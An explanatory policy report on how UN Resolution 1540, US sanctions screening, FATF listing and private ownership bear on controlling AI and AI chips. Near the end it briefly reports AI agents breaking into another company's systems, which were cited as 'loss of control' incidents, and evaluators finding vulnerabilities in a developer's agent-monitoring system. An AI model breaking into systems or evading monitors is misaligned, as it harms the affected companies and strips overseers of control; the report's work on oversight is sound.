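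Compliance has been uneven in South-East Asia, through which many smuggled AI chips have passed. *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, reports that six of the eleven members of the regional association ASEAN have passed export control laws, although export controls have been compulsory for all eleven since 2004.

Many governments lack the staff and money to implement the resolution better. The committee tries to match their requests for help with offers from other states and organisations, and in August 2025 its chair reported 33 requests from 24 countries. States find it difficult to get help this way, according to the Stimson Center. Training may help more. The committee took part in 26 outreach events in 2025, and in February 2026 India taught officials from nine Asian and African countries about trade controls. But naming an official as a contact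 point does not guarantee that the official can do the job. When researchers surveyed the contact points of 105 states, they received 34 replies, and many respondents were unclear about their role.

Wuchte argues that the best measure of Resolution 1540's success is that non-state actors appear not to have held weapons of mass destruction over twenty years. He also credits programmes linked to the resolution with putting radiation detectors in nearly all ports. The detectors are a real achievement, but the absence of weapons is weaker evidence of success, because they are very hard to make and terrorists had rarely obtained them before 2004 either.

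### The dispute over experts and the work programme

The committee works by consensus, and in 2025 its members failed to agree on six drafts of a work programme. The Council did not appoint chairs for its committees until 29 May, a delay that Security Council Report's *August 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) calls unprecedented. On 6 August the new chair, Eloy Alfaro de Alba of Panama, told the Council that members were still working on the programme, which would cover a period ending in January 2026. He also urged them to fill the vacant posts in the Group of Experts, which is supposed to have nine members.

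According to the UN's account of the same meeting, the United States accused Russia of keeping the experts away from conferences and training, especially events that Western countries sponsored or that dealt with subjects such as synthetic pathogens. It accused China of blocking the work programme by promoting false claims about how export controls affect trade. China rejected the charge. Russia said the committee must keep strictly to its mandate and must not be made to oversee states.

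The UK government's *The United Kingdom reiterates its call for all states to fully implement* (2025) supports part of the American complaint. It criticises "unwarranted objections from some committee members" to the experts' travel but does not name the members. The rules make such obstruction easy, because the experts' proposals go ahead only if no committee member objects.

The committee has since settled the argument over its programme, at least for 2026. Britain, its vice-chair since 2011, prepared a single draft, and the members adopted it with minor changes. Laura Navalta, the British official responsible, told UNODA that the drafters had avoided anything likely to cause disagreement. The committee also approved its first voluntary guide to export controls in autumn 2025, fourteen years after the Council asked it to consider preparing technical guidance.

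The dispute over the experts continued. Only six of the nine expert posts were filled in March 2026, and in June Navalta was still calling for the other three to be filled. The United States wants the committee to supervise the experts less closely, while Russia wants the committee to direct them strictly. The experts are preparing the next comprehensive review, due by December 2027.

### What the resolution already covers when AI helps make a biological weapon

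Resolution 1540 already requires every state to have a law against using an AI model to try to turn a pathogen into a weapon. The second duty covers developing a biological weapon, or attempting to, with any tools. It also covers accomplices, so the law should reach anyone who knowingly disables a model's safeguards for that person or pays for their access.

If the company that runs a model does not know that a user is seeking help with a weapon, it would not normally count as an accomplice under criminal law, and Resolution 1540 does not require governments to treat it as one. The resolution also does not expressly require developers to test models for dangerous biological abilities, refuse certain questions or report the people who ask them.

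The third duty could cover AI models, depending on how one reads "related materials". The term includes technology that "could be used" to design or produce these weapons, provided that a treaty, a supplier arrangement or a national control list covers it. The DNA-building machines on the Australia Group's list qualify. A model's weights could qualify if a government put them on its own list. The United States listed the weights of the most advanced closed models in January 2025, in the AI Diffusion Rule. It announced four months later that it would not enforce the rule, and formally removed the entry in November 2026. Read literally, the definition included any of those models that could help design a biological weapon while the entry stood, at least for the United States. Other governments would probably deny that an American list created duties for them, for the reason Pakistan gave in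 2004.

The resolution also covers "means of delivery", but only unmanned systems "specially designed" to carry these weapons. This would include an autonomous drone built to spread a pathogen, but not an ordinary commercial drone with AI navigation unless someone had modified it for that purpose.

AI-assisted cyberattacks, fraud and conventional weapons fall outside the resolution unless they are connected with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

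### Proposals to extend or copy it

Punzi (2024), in *New technologies and AI*, wants the Council to widen the resolution to expressly cover AI's effect on the development and spread of weapons of mass destruction, with guidelines for applying the new provisions, partly because dual-use technology seems to fall outside the present text. That reason is hard to accept, because the resolution defines related materials by what they could be used for, and Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst read this definition as including dual-use goods.

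Punzi also suggests that generative AI could itself become a weapon of mass destruction, partly because demagogues can use it to deceive people on a large scale. Classifying it that way would have absurd results, because states would have to forbid all private people and companies from possessing it, including newspapers trying to expose the deception.

Nicolini's *Reassessing Non-Proliferation in the Age of Autonomous Systems* focuses more on AI-enabled weapons such as the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone. UN experts reported that it may have attacked people in Libya in 2020 without human control, though this is disputed. She argues that the resolution cannot cover AI without amendment because its drafters had physical items in mind and states have never applied it to AI. The lack of state practice is the stronger argument, since the resolution's definition of "related materials" expressly includes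 technology.

Nicolini suggests that the Security Council could amend Resolution 1540 to add AI to its definitions, require national laws on AI-enabled weapons and oblige states to report on private AI development that affects security. Or it could pass a separate resolution on emerging technologies, with controls on access to cloud computing for training AI and international oversight of private developers. She thinks amending the resolution would avoid the political difficulty of negotiating a new text, but might stretch it too far.

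Amendment seems to offer little political advantage. A permanent member could veto either option, and the same states would object to the same provisions. Governments that dislike the existing duties could also use the amendment negotiations to weaken those duties.

Kim (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, is more cautious and proposes no new text. He starts from the four things a licensing officer considers: the item, its destination, its stated use and its user. AI makes the first three less informative. A general technique is hard to list, a customer can rent computing power without importing chips, and a buyer can retrain a model for another purpose. Kim cites an experiment in which researchers adapted a daytime surveillance model to work at night using only infrared images, without the original training data.

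Officials would then have to rely mainly on who the user is. Governments disagree about which users are dangerous, except for well-known terrorist groups, and their judgments tend to follow their foreign policy. Kim worries that a resolution about non-state actors would gradually become one about rival states. The American chip controls partly support this worry, since they now depend heavily on where a customer's parent company is headquartered.

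### Could an AI version work?

A direct copy of Resolution 1540 for AI would forbid states from helping private actors obtain dangerous AI, require criminal laws against obtaining it, and require controls on the materials needed to build it. The first difficulty is defining "dangerous AI". Resolution 1540 did not need its own list because treaties and supplier groups had already written several. An AI version could use existing entries for advanced chips and chip-making machines, but there is no agreed list of dangerous models.

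A technical list of what to control would be difficult to write even for a narrow category of AI. In 2020 the United States introduced a control on software that analyses geographical images. One criterion was the use of a deep convolutional neural network, a standard method for recognising objects in pictures. Kim recounts that companies such as ride-hailing services objected that this merely described a widely used technique. A resolution could avoid the need for a list by defining the harm instead, for example by requiring states to criminalise the use of AI to disable a power grid. But states would then be punishing misuse without controlling the models that make it possible.

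Some states may also lack the capacity to enforce such a duty. A government that has not managed to pass an ordinary export control law in over twenty years is unlikely to be able to assess a model's weights. This matters less for training the most advanced models, since few countries have the huge data centres required, than for rented computing power and stolen weights, because an operator or thief can move to the country with the weakest controls. Unlike Resolution 1540, a new resolution could therefore put heavier duties on states that host large data centres or leading developers, and ask the others mainly for criminal laws and cooperation.

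The third difficulty, that leading AI developers are lawful companies while the resolution's second duty treats private actors as would-be criminals, is smaller than it first appears. The resolution defines a non-state actor as a person or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State", and Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst note that this can include an ordinary company that ships chemical weapons without permission. The third duty covers everyone who handles the materials, lawful or not. An AI version could likewise let developers work under a state's authority while requiring them to secure their model weights and screen certain customers. But if that authority took the form of a licence to develop or release models, the United States would have to reverse its position, since the White House ruled out mandatory licensing in June 2026.

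Even then, Resolution 1540 would be only a partial model for governing AI. It is meant to stop dangerous things from passing from lawful holders to unlawful ones. That aim fits cases such as the theft of a model's weights or a front company renting chips for a terrorist group, but not a lawful developer releasing a model that turns out to be unsafe, because there the developer's own decision creates the danger. The resolution also left the nuclear powers' arsenals alone, and South Africa, Indonesia and others complained in 2007 that it neglected disarmament. Countries without leading AI companies could make a similar complaint about a resolution that required them to police their citizens while the United States and China kept building more capable models.

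None of the proposals has a clear route through the Council. Wuchte wrote in 2024 that the 1540 committee had been reluctant even to discuss AI, and the Stimson Center considers any expansion highly aspirational while relations between the major powers remain poor. UN staff have gone further than the committee. In September 2025 they began a project on emerging technologies with a group of British universities (UNODA, *1540 TechHorizon Launched*, 2025). They are also seeking money for an AI tool to help officials recognise controlled goods.

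The committee could take a smaller step without a new resolution by adding a question to its matrix about whether each state's criminal law covers people who knowingly use AI to help someone make a biological weapon. The matrix was last revised in 2017, and in August 2025 South Korea asked the committee to consider whether it still reflects current technology. The committee's 2027 review would be a good time to add the question. Every member would still have to agree, and Russia has already listed "digital development and information security" among the subjects it wants kept out of the committee's work.

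## How sanctions make banks and suppliers do the enforcing

Resolution 1540 relies on governments, many of which lack the staff to enforce it. Financial sanctions rely much more on banks. A bank that handles a payment for a sanctioned company can lose far more than it earns from it, so banks employ people to look for such payments. The US Treasury runs the most powerful version of this system. Its Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) publishes lists of sanctioned people and companies and penalises those who deal with them.

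### One payment through a bank

Suppose a trading company in Dubai owes a supplier in Malaysia $200,000 for machine parts. Neither company is American, but the price is in dollars, and their banks settle dollar payments through accounts they both hold at a bank in New York, called correspondent accounts. Once the payment reaches New York, the bank there has to apply US sanctions to it.

The *Wolfsberg Guidance on Sanctions Screening* (2020), published by the Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks, distinguishes two kinds of check. In customer screening, a bank compares its own customers with the sanctions lists. In transaction screening, it looks for listed people and companies in individual payments. The bank in Dubai can do both, but the New York bank may know the trading company only as a name in a payment message, so it depends mostly on transaction screening.

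FFIEC's *Office of Foreign Assets Control*, part of the manual for American bank examiners, describes what should happen next:

1. Before the New York bank executes the payment, it compares the names in the message with OFAC's list, usually with software that also catches misspellings and variant names.
2. If the software finds a possible match, the bank works out whether it is real. Many matches are false, because different people and companies have similar names.
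3. If a listed party has an interest in the payment, the bank must block it. It accepts the money and puts it in a separate account that earns interest.
4. If the payment is illegal but no listed party has an interest in it, the bank rejects it. This can happen when two unlisted companies trade with a country under sanctions.
5. In both cases the bank reports to OFAC within 10 business days.

Blocking is much worse for the sender than rejection, because the sender cannot cancel the payment and get the money back. The money stays in the blocked account until OFAC licenses its release, takes the target off the list or ends the sanctions programme.

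### Tracing the owners

A sanctioned businessman can register a new company in an afternoon, and its name will not be on any sanctions list. Under its 50 percent rule, OFAC therefore treats a company as blocked if one or more blocked persons own at least half of it in total, directly or indirectly.

The Commerce Department copied this test in its September 2025 affiliates rule for the Entity List. In an example from the department's Federal Register notice, Companies A and B are on the list. A owns 35% of Company C and B owns 15%, which makes 50%, so the restrictions extend to C. They also extend to Company D, because C owns half of it.

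The rule treats each company in the chain as either covered or not, and a covered company's whole stake in the next one counts. D is therefore covered, even though A and B together indirectly own only a quarter of it (50% of 50%). If B sold one percentage point of C, the listed share would drop to 49%, and neither C nor D would be covered automatically.

Americans may not deal with a company that OFAC blocks unless they have a licence or an exemption. The affiliates rule would instead require an exporter to get a licence for goods and technology that its customer's listed owners cannot freely buy. If the owners face different restrictions, the strictest apply. For example, if officials presume refusal of licence applications for A but judge those for B case by case, they would presume refusal for C, even if A held the 15% and B the 35%.

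An exporter could be liable under the affiliates rule even if it didn't know who owned its customer. If it could not work out how much of the customer belonged to a company on the restricted list, it would have to settle that question, apply for a licence or find an exemption before shipping. Yet the Commerce Department expected the main change to produce only about 170 more licence applications a year. Most of the work would fall on companies that check their customers and then find no problem or drop the sale, without applying for a licence.

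The affiliates rule was in force for only about six weeks before the Commerce Department suspended it under the truce with China. The suspension now runs through 10 January 2027, as does the extended truce, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). The rule will then come back into force unless the department acts again. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) advises exporters to prepare for its return, which may depend as much on trade diplomacy as on compliance.

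Both tests measure ownership rather than control, so a sanctioned owner has a reason to give shares away on paper. The Russian oligarch Vladimir Potanin transferred a Cypriot company to four foundations in Liechtenstein, one for the benefit of each of his young children. OFAC's *Guidance on Sham Transactions and Sanctions Evasion* (2026) reports that the agency decided he still had an interest in the foundations, and that it kept their money from passing through American banks. The guidance advises companies to consider whether the price was realistic, whether the new owner is a relative, and whether the previous owner still uses or manages the property. Screening software cannot answer most of these questions, so a person has to read the documents.

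Firms that ignore what they know about their clients can face large penalties. In June 2025 OFAC imposed a penalty of $215,988,868 on GVA Capital, a venture capital firm in San Francisco. From April 2018 to May 2021 the firm managed an investment for a sanctioned Russian oligarch through his nephew, knowing that the nephew was acting for him. It also failed to comply with an OFAC subpoena.

### Why a foreign bank obeys

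GVA Capital was an American firm, so OFAC had direct power over it. The bank in Dubai is not American, but it needs its correspondent account in New York to offer dollar payments, and the Treasury can restrict that account or have it closed. The bank may face civil or criminal penalties if its payments cause an American bank to violate sanctions. The Treasury can also impose secondary sanctions, which are penalties on companies in third countries that deal with a sanctioned party.

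The US Treasury has used these powers heavily in Operation Economic Outcast, a campaign against Iran that began in August 2026. On 5 October it warned foreign banks still dealing with sanctioned Iranian banks that it could target them "at any time without advance notification", according to Geo News' *Foreign banks doing business with Iran face US sanctions without warning* (2026). By then it had already sanctioned nine banks, exchange houses, digital-asset platforms and similar businesses in Turkey, the United Arab Emirates, Lebanon, Russia and Iran, according to National Law Review's *Treasury Expands Operation Economic Outcast Toolbox With Focus on Foreign Financial Institutions*. One was Turkey's Golden Global Bank, which the Treasury accuses of offering correspondent services to Iranian banks.

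The Treasury can also cut a bank off from the dollar without putting it on OFAC's list. Its financial crimes unit, FinCEN, has proposed a rule that would bar American banks from keeping correspondent accounts for the Emirati operations of Banque Misr, an Egyptian bank. Mondaq's *'Operation Economic Outcast' Targets Iran-linked Banking And Financial Facilitation Networks* (2026) reports FinCEN's allegation that the bank processed about $1.8 billion between January 2024 and June 2026 for 103 companies potentially connected to Iran's hidden banking networks. FinCEN has not proved this in court, and it put the rule out for public comment before deciding. But other banks can see that they might lose all their dollar business over 103 customers, a bigger loss than turning most customers away.

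The threat of sanctions is less believable against a very large bank. Mondaq's *Too Big To Sanction* (2026) notes that listing one can cut depositors off from their money, disrupt innocent businesses and force a government to step in. Most banks OFAC has listed in recent years had already lost most of their ties to the wider economy.

### The Financial Action Task Force

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) uses banks' caution to put pressure on governments. It is a small intergovernmental body in Paris that sets standards against money laundering, terrorist financing and the financing of weapons proliferation. It has no founding treaty and cannot fine anyone. States review one another's laws, and how well those laws work, in mutual evaluations. Powerful members are reviewed too, and in October 2026 the plenary, FATF's decision-making body, adopted an evaluation of the United States, according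 to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*.

The plenary meets three times a year and updates two public lists. The "grey list" names countries that have serious weaknesses but have agreed to fix them by set dates. The "blacklist" contains Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. FATF calls for countermeasures against the first two and for closer checks on business with Myanmar. National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026) stresses that American banks' legal duties still come from American law, and that FATF does not ask banks to investigate every customer from a grey-listed country more closely.

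Foreign banks often do so anyway, which makes payments slower and more expensive. allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026) describes how Côte d'Ivoire responded after FATF listed it in October 2024. Over the next two years the country strengthened its supervision of banks, gave investigators better access to information on who owns companies, and prosecuted more money laundering. FATF inspectors then visited to check the reforms, and the plenary removed the country from the list on 30 October 2026.

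That is fast compared with Resolution 1540. Some states still have no export control law more than twenty years after it was adopted. The timing suggests that listing helped, although the government might have made some of the reforms anyway. Completing FATF's action plan also doesn't show that less dirty money passes through the country. Reforms can also fail to last. Iraq went back on the grey list in June 2026, eight years after leaving FATF's monitoring, as Shafaq News' *Global financial watchdog returns Iraq to financial crime list* reports.

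Listing probably works best on governments that are able to reform but have not made it a priority. Across the world's least developed countries, FATF's assessors rated effectiveness as low for 84% of the outcomes they examined. A government without trained investigators still needs time to train them after foreign banks become suspicious, and in the meantime its citizens pay more to move money.

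### Lawful customers that banks refuse

A bank may lose much more by accepting a sanctioned customer than by refusing a lawful one. When it is unsure, refusing is usually safer, so it may turn away people it could lawfully serve, which lawyers call over-compliance. Charities and migrants who send small sums to dangerous places are especially exposed, because their payments earn the bank very little and take a lot of checking. In February 2026, FATF urged governments to make sure that measures against Myanmar did not disrupt humanitarian aid, legitimate non-profit work or remittances, according to Business Standard's *FATF adds Kuwait, Papua New Guinea to increased monitoring list* (2026).

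Governments can protect such payments with general licences, which are standing permissions that anyone may use. But they can also withdraw those licences. Orrick's *Operation Economic Outcast* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OFAC suspended five general licences for Iran, including those for personal remittances and educational activities. A bank that had spent money learning to use those licences may hesitate to rely on the next ones.

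The best-documented recent case of how far private enforcement can go is that of Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC). President Trump imposed sanctions on him in February 2025 over the court's investigations of Americans and Israelis. That May, the Associated Press article *Trump’s sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal’s work* (Quell, 2025) reported ICC staff as saying that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to a Swiss provider. His bank accounts in Britain, his home country, had also been blocked.

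Microsoft disputes part of this. It said it had been in touch with the court throughout the process that led to "the disconnection of its sanctioned official from Microsoft services", and that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the ICC. It would be wrong to say that Microsoft cut off the court. According to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*, the company later asked a British parliamentary committee to correct the record and maintained that the court had made the decisions about user access. The two versions agree that Khan lost his account but differ over who made that decision.

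Judges whom the United States sanctioned later describe similar losses. Beti Hohler told the European Parliament that companies had blocked or cancelled her Apple, Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal accounts without notice, according to ERR's *Mitmed ICC kohtunikud jäid USA sanktsioonide hammasrataste vahele*, an Estonian summary of a report in The Times. American companies had to stop most dealings with her. Realtid's *Stängda konton* reports that European banks have also closed the accounts of ICC officials for fear of American sanctions, although US rules do not necessarily bind them. The Canadian judge Kimberly Prost lost credit cards issued in the Netherlands and Canada.

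On 9 October 2026 the United States imposed sanctions on the International Criminal Court itself. This time OFAC issued general licences at once. One covers email, web hosting and video conferencing, and the broadest, for the court's ordinary operations, runs until 7 April 2027, according to National Law Review's *U.S. Sanctions the International Criminal Court Itself* (2026) and Cybernews' *US sanctions on the ICC strengthen the case for European tech sovereignty* (2026). Peter Harrell of Georgetown University, cited by Cybernews, thinks Washington wanted to avoid giving Europeans another reason to stop using American technology companies. The court was already moving its office computers from Microsoft software to open-source alternatives and making new banking arrangements, according to Khaleej Times' *US imposes sanctions on International Criminal Court* (2026).

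### Payment routes outside the dollar

States under heavier sanctions have gone further. Russia's VTB Bank has opened correspondent accounts with Iranian banks so the two countries can settle trade in rials and roubles, according to Mondaq's *OFAC Targets Financial And Digital Asset Networks Under Operation Economic Outcast* (2026). OFAC also alleges that in June and July 2026 an Iranian financier used the cryptocurrency exchange BitBank to send hundreds of millions of dollars in Bitcoin to Iran's Revolutionary Guards.

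In September 2026, OFAC listed VTB for its dealings with Iran, but the bank had been under US sanctions since February 2022 and had little American business left to lose. The new listing matters mainly as a warning to banks that still deal with VTB. Each bank that Washington cuts off becomes a possible partner for other sanctioned banks. But rials and roubles are a poor substitute for dollars, because a supplier in Malaysia would have trouble spending them.

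Iran has not given up the dollar either. Its exchange houses and their partners use thousands of front companies in several countries, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Operation Economic Outcast Expands Focus On Iran's Oil And Shadow Banking Networks* (2026). Name screening misses a front company until someone discovers it, and the 50 percent rule doesn't help if a hired stranger holds the shares.

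### What AI companies could check

Chip makers, data centres and AI developers also have customers, invoices and compliance staff, so a government could make them screen as banks do. How well this would work depends on what each of them can observe:

| Company | Usually knows | Usually does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | The buyer, its declared owners and the number of chips | Who gets the chips after a resale, and who uses them |
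| Data centre | The paying customer, its declared owners and how much computing it rents | What the computing is for, and whether the customer passes it on |
| Developer running a closed model | The account, the number of requests and their content | The person behind the account, and what they do with the answers |

A chip maker is in a weaker position than a bank to notice a suspicious customer, because it may deal with each chip only once. A New York bank handles every payment through its accounts, so each new payment gives it another chance. Nvidia had sold chips to Megaspeed long before anyone established that about 50,000 of them were unaccounted for.

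Data centres are the closest match. They bill customers for computing power, so they already measure how much each one uses. They could also trace ownership with the Treasury's method. If Company D in the earlier example wanted to rent 1,000 chips, the operator would have to trace D's ownership through C to A and B. The chip rule of November 2026 already makes sellers find out whether data centres check their customers' ownership. But the same 1,000 chips could be training a model for drug discovery or for weapons design, and an operator that promises its customers privacy often can't tell which.

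A developer that runs a closed model on its own servers can read what users ask, subject to its privacy promises, so it has better evidence of their purpose than a bank gets from a payment. But it knows much less than a bank about who they are. In June 2026, Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality. A determined user can also spread requests over hundreds of accounts, as Iran spreads payments over front companies. If someone splits the work between several developers or data centres, none of them will see the total. Reports to a single authority, like those OFAC receives within 10 business days, would help.

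#### What would replace access to dollars

Banks accept these burdens because they need dollars. For data centres, the nearest equivalent is the supply of advanced chips. An operator that served prohibited customers could lose the right to buy more chips, spare parts and technical support. A developer could lose the computing power it rents. Chip makers sell the chips, so they would need a different incentive. They would face large fines, and foreign makers would also risk losing American technology and equipment.

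Losing access to chips takes longer to hurt a company than losing access to dollars. A bank that loses its correspondent accounts may be unable to make a dollar payment the next morning, while a data centre can keep using the chips it has for years. The threat of losing chips is strongest against companies that plan to expand, because customers will want the newest hardware. It will weaken if Huawei can export enough good chips. As with VTB, Washington would have little left to take away from a Chinese developer that already trains on Chinese chips. Developers also can't screen the users of an open-weight model once they have downloaded it, whatever the incentive.

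Over-compliance could be worse in AI than in banking. If a developer earns $20 a month from a subscriber but could lose millions over one prohibited customer, its cheapest policy is to refuse whole countries. The government could reduce this pressure by protecting companies from liability if they carry out a defined set of checks, even when a prohibited customer gets through. It could also create a complaints process for refused customers, which would have helped the ICC's judges.

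Each government would still have to supervise the companies, and a body like FATF could compare how well governments do it. Its members could review one another's oversight of data centres without a treaty or a Security Council vote, and there are already proposals to certify states for AI. But FATF's grey list works because banks treat a listed country as a risk to themselves. A list for AI would need chip suppliers to do the same, and a supplier has much less reason to be cautious about a large order than a bank has about a small transfer.

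## What private ownership of AI prevents governments from doing

Governments developed many of their tools for controlling dangerous technology around nuclear materials, which they had produced themselves and at first owned. Companies finance, build and run advanced AI, so a government that wants to control it has to work through them. This limits what officials can know and whom they can command. But some of these limits come from gaps in the law, which a government could close without owning the AI.

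### State uranium and private chips

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the federal government the only lawful owner of fissionable material. Congress let companies build and run reactors from 1954 and own nuclear fuel from 1964, but only under licence. In the European Union, the Euratom Community legally owns such material under the Euratom treaty, even inside a privately run power station, and the operator has only a right to use it. American law treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen worked it out.

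Inspectors can also measure nuclear material. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as a "significant quantity", roughly what a first bomb might require, and checks operators' records against the material they hold. An inventory of model weights would be much less useful, because a thief can copy the weights and leave the original in place.

The private share of AI computing power has grown. Human Progress quotes an Epoch AI finding that industry owned about 40% of the computing power in a dataset of AI supercomputers in 2019 and 80% in 2025. By the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing power, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google had about a quarter of the total, mostly in chips it designed itself. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts the share of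 all Chinese companies at just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips and chips they rent abroad.

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of this hardware. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. The companies that understand the most advanced models therefore often do not own the chips, so a government needs the cooperation of both the developers and the chip owners. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) found that the leading developers do not yet use most of the world's AI computing power, so watching them alone would not be enough.

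Governments regulate privately owned airlines, drug companies and nuclear power stations without asking for their agreement. An opinion article in fDi Intelligence therefore goes too far in concluding from private ownership that governments "must strike agreements with big tech firms" to carry out export controls. A more useful question is which difficulties would remain if a government passed the laws it needed.

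### Officials depend on developers for information

A licensing officer can read a chip's speed from a data sheet, but someone has to test a model to find out whether it would help a novice grow a pathogen or conceal its own mistakes from its developer. The developer holds much of the best evidence, such as unreleased versions, training records and logs of misbehaviour.

In 2026 two developers let outsiders see some of this evidence. METR, a non-profit in California that evaluates AI models, spent about eleven weeks studying how fast Anthropic was improving its models. It estimated that the models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, although the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but considered that figure very uncertain.

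METR also compared its findings with the risk report Anthropic had published in August and concluded that the report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. An official who relied on Anthropic's report would have underestimated how quickly the risks might be growing.

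Readers of METR's own report have to take a lot on trust too. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is a serious argument against publishing the evidence, but it doesn't explain why a government inspector with a duty of secrecy should not see it.

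In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees offices, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Other evaluators get less. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

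OpenAI followed on 16 November by reaching agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September, after news that OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes Apollo's terms, which fall well short of that promise.

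| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Internal systems, much as Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and researchers |
| Main limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | No internal Slack messages; OpenAI must know before substantive talks with staff it has not approved |
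| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto findings but can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can ask for redactions, though not just because a finding is unfavourable |

Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said staff interviews matter because employees "tell you what you're missing" (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

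Outside evaluators can find flaws even with limited access. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had found several new vulnerabilities in three weeks of attacking OpenAI's internal system for monitoring its AI agents. But thezvi points out that none of OpenAI's four new assessments checks whether the company keeps its own safety commitments. The developers also choose the evaluators, who do not work for a government.

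The federal government's review of new models is voluntary. The framework for that review was still confidential in September, when advocacy groups asked President Trump to publish it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

Medicine regulators also depend on companies for most of their evidence, but a drug company that withholds its trial results doesn't get approval to sell the drug. A similar power over AI models would remove much of the difficulty, provided the government also hired people who could interpret the evidence. Courts can compel disclosure too, though usually after something has gone wrong. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

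### Nvidia's opposition to the chip controls

The company best placed to enforce a control can also be the one that loses most from it. When the US government required licences to export Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, Nvidia expected to write off up to $5.5 billion in inventory and purchase commitments. With so much money at stake, it fought such rules.

In January 2025 Nvidia publicly attacked the AI Diffusion Rule, and four months later the Trump administration abandoned it. In July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met the president, and within days the company announced that the government would allow H20 sales to China again. That autumn Nvidia opposed the GAIN AI Act, a bill requiring chip makers to serve American customers before exporting advanced chips to China. The Senate had included the bill in its version of the annual defence act, but the final version in December left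 it out. That month Trump also agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20.

This sequence does not prove that lobbying caused the decisions. The administration had its own reasons, including its trade talks with Beijing, a share of the revenue, and a wish for other countries to build on American technology. Nvidia also failed to prevent the initial H20 restriction, the rule on rented computing power, and the December agreement in Congress to add chip measures to the defence bill.

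Other companies have lobbied on the opposite side. Microsoft and Amazon, which buy enormous numbers of chips, supported the GAIN AI Act. Anthropic has long argued for stricter chip controls, which would also hold back its Chinese competitors. A government can learn from firms that disagree, but it needs its own figures on sales, prices and likely losses so that it doesn't have to choose between the estimates of interested parties.

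### Developers choose their own customers

In September 2025, Anthropic stopped serving companies more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from countries where it does not offer its products, such as China. The ban applied wherever the customer operated. No law required it, and Anthropic expected to lose hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. The Commerce Department suspended its own 50% ownership test as part of a truce between the United States and China, but Anthropic could keep its rule whatever the two governments agreed.

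Private discretion can therefore serve a government's aims, sometimes more steadily than the government does. It is less satisfactory when others urgently need the product. In June 2026, Anthropic decided to give Mythos 5 only to a few trusted organisations, for cyber defence. This was cautious and probably better than releasing it to everybody, but it meant that a private company decided whose systems would be defended first. A foreign hospital or finance ministry that was left out had no published criteria to meet and no authority to appeal to.

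The US government can overrule such a choice, as it did for 18 days with that month's export directive. Most other governments can bar an American model from their own markets, but they have no comparable way to make its developer supply them. Better US laws would not remove this limit, and public ownership in the United States would hardly help these governments either.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

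The American military has had trouble getting the terms it wants from an American AI developer, even though it is a very large customer. It signed a $200 million contract with Anthropic in July 2025, and that September it insisted on being able to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. This account comes from Anthropic's court petition, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

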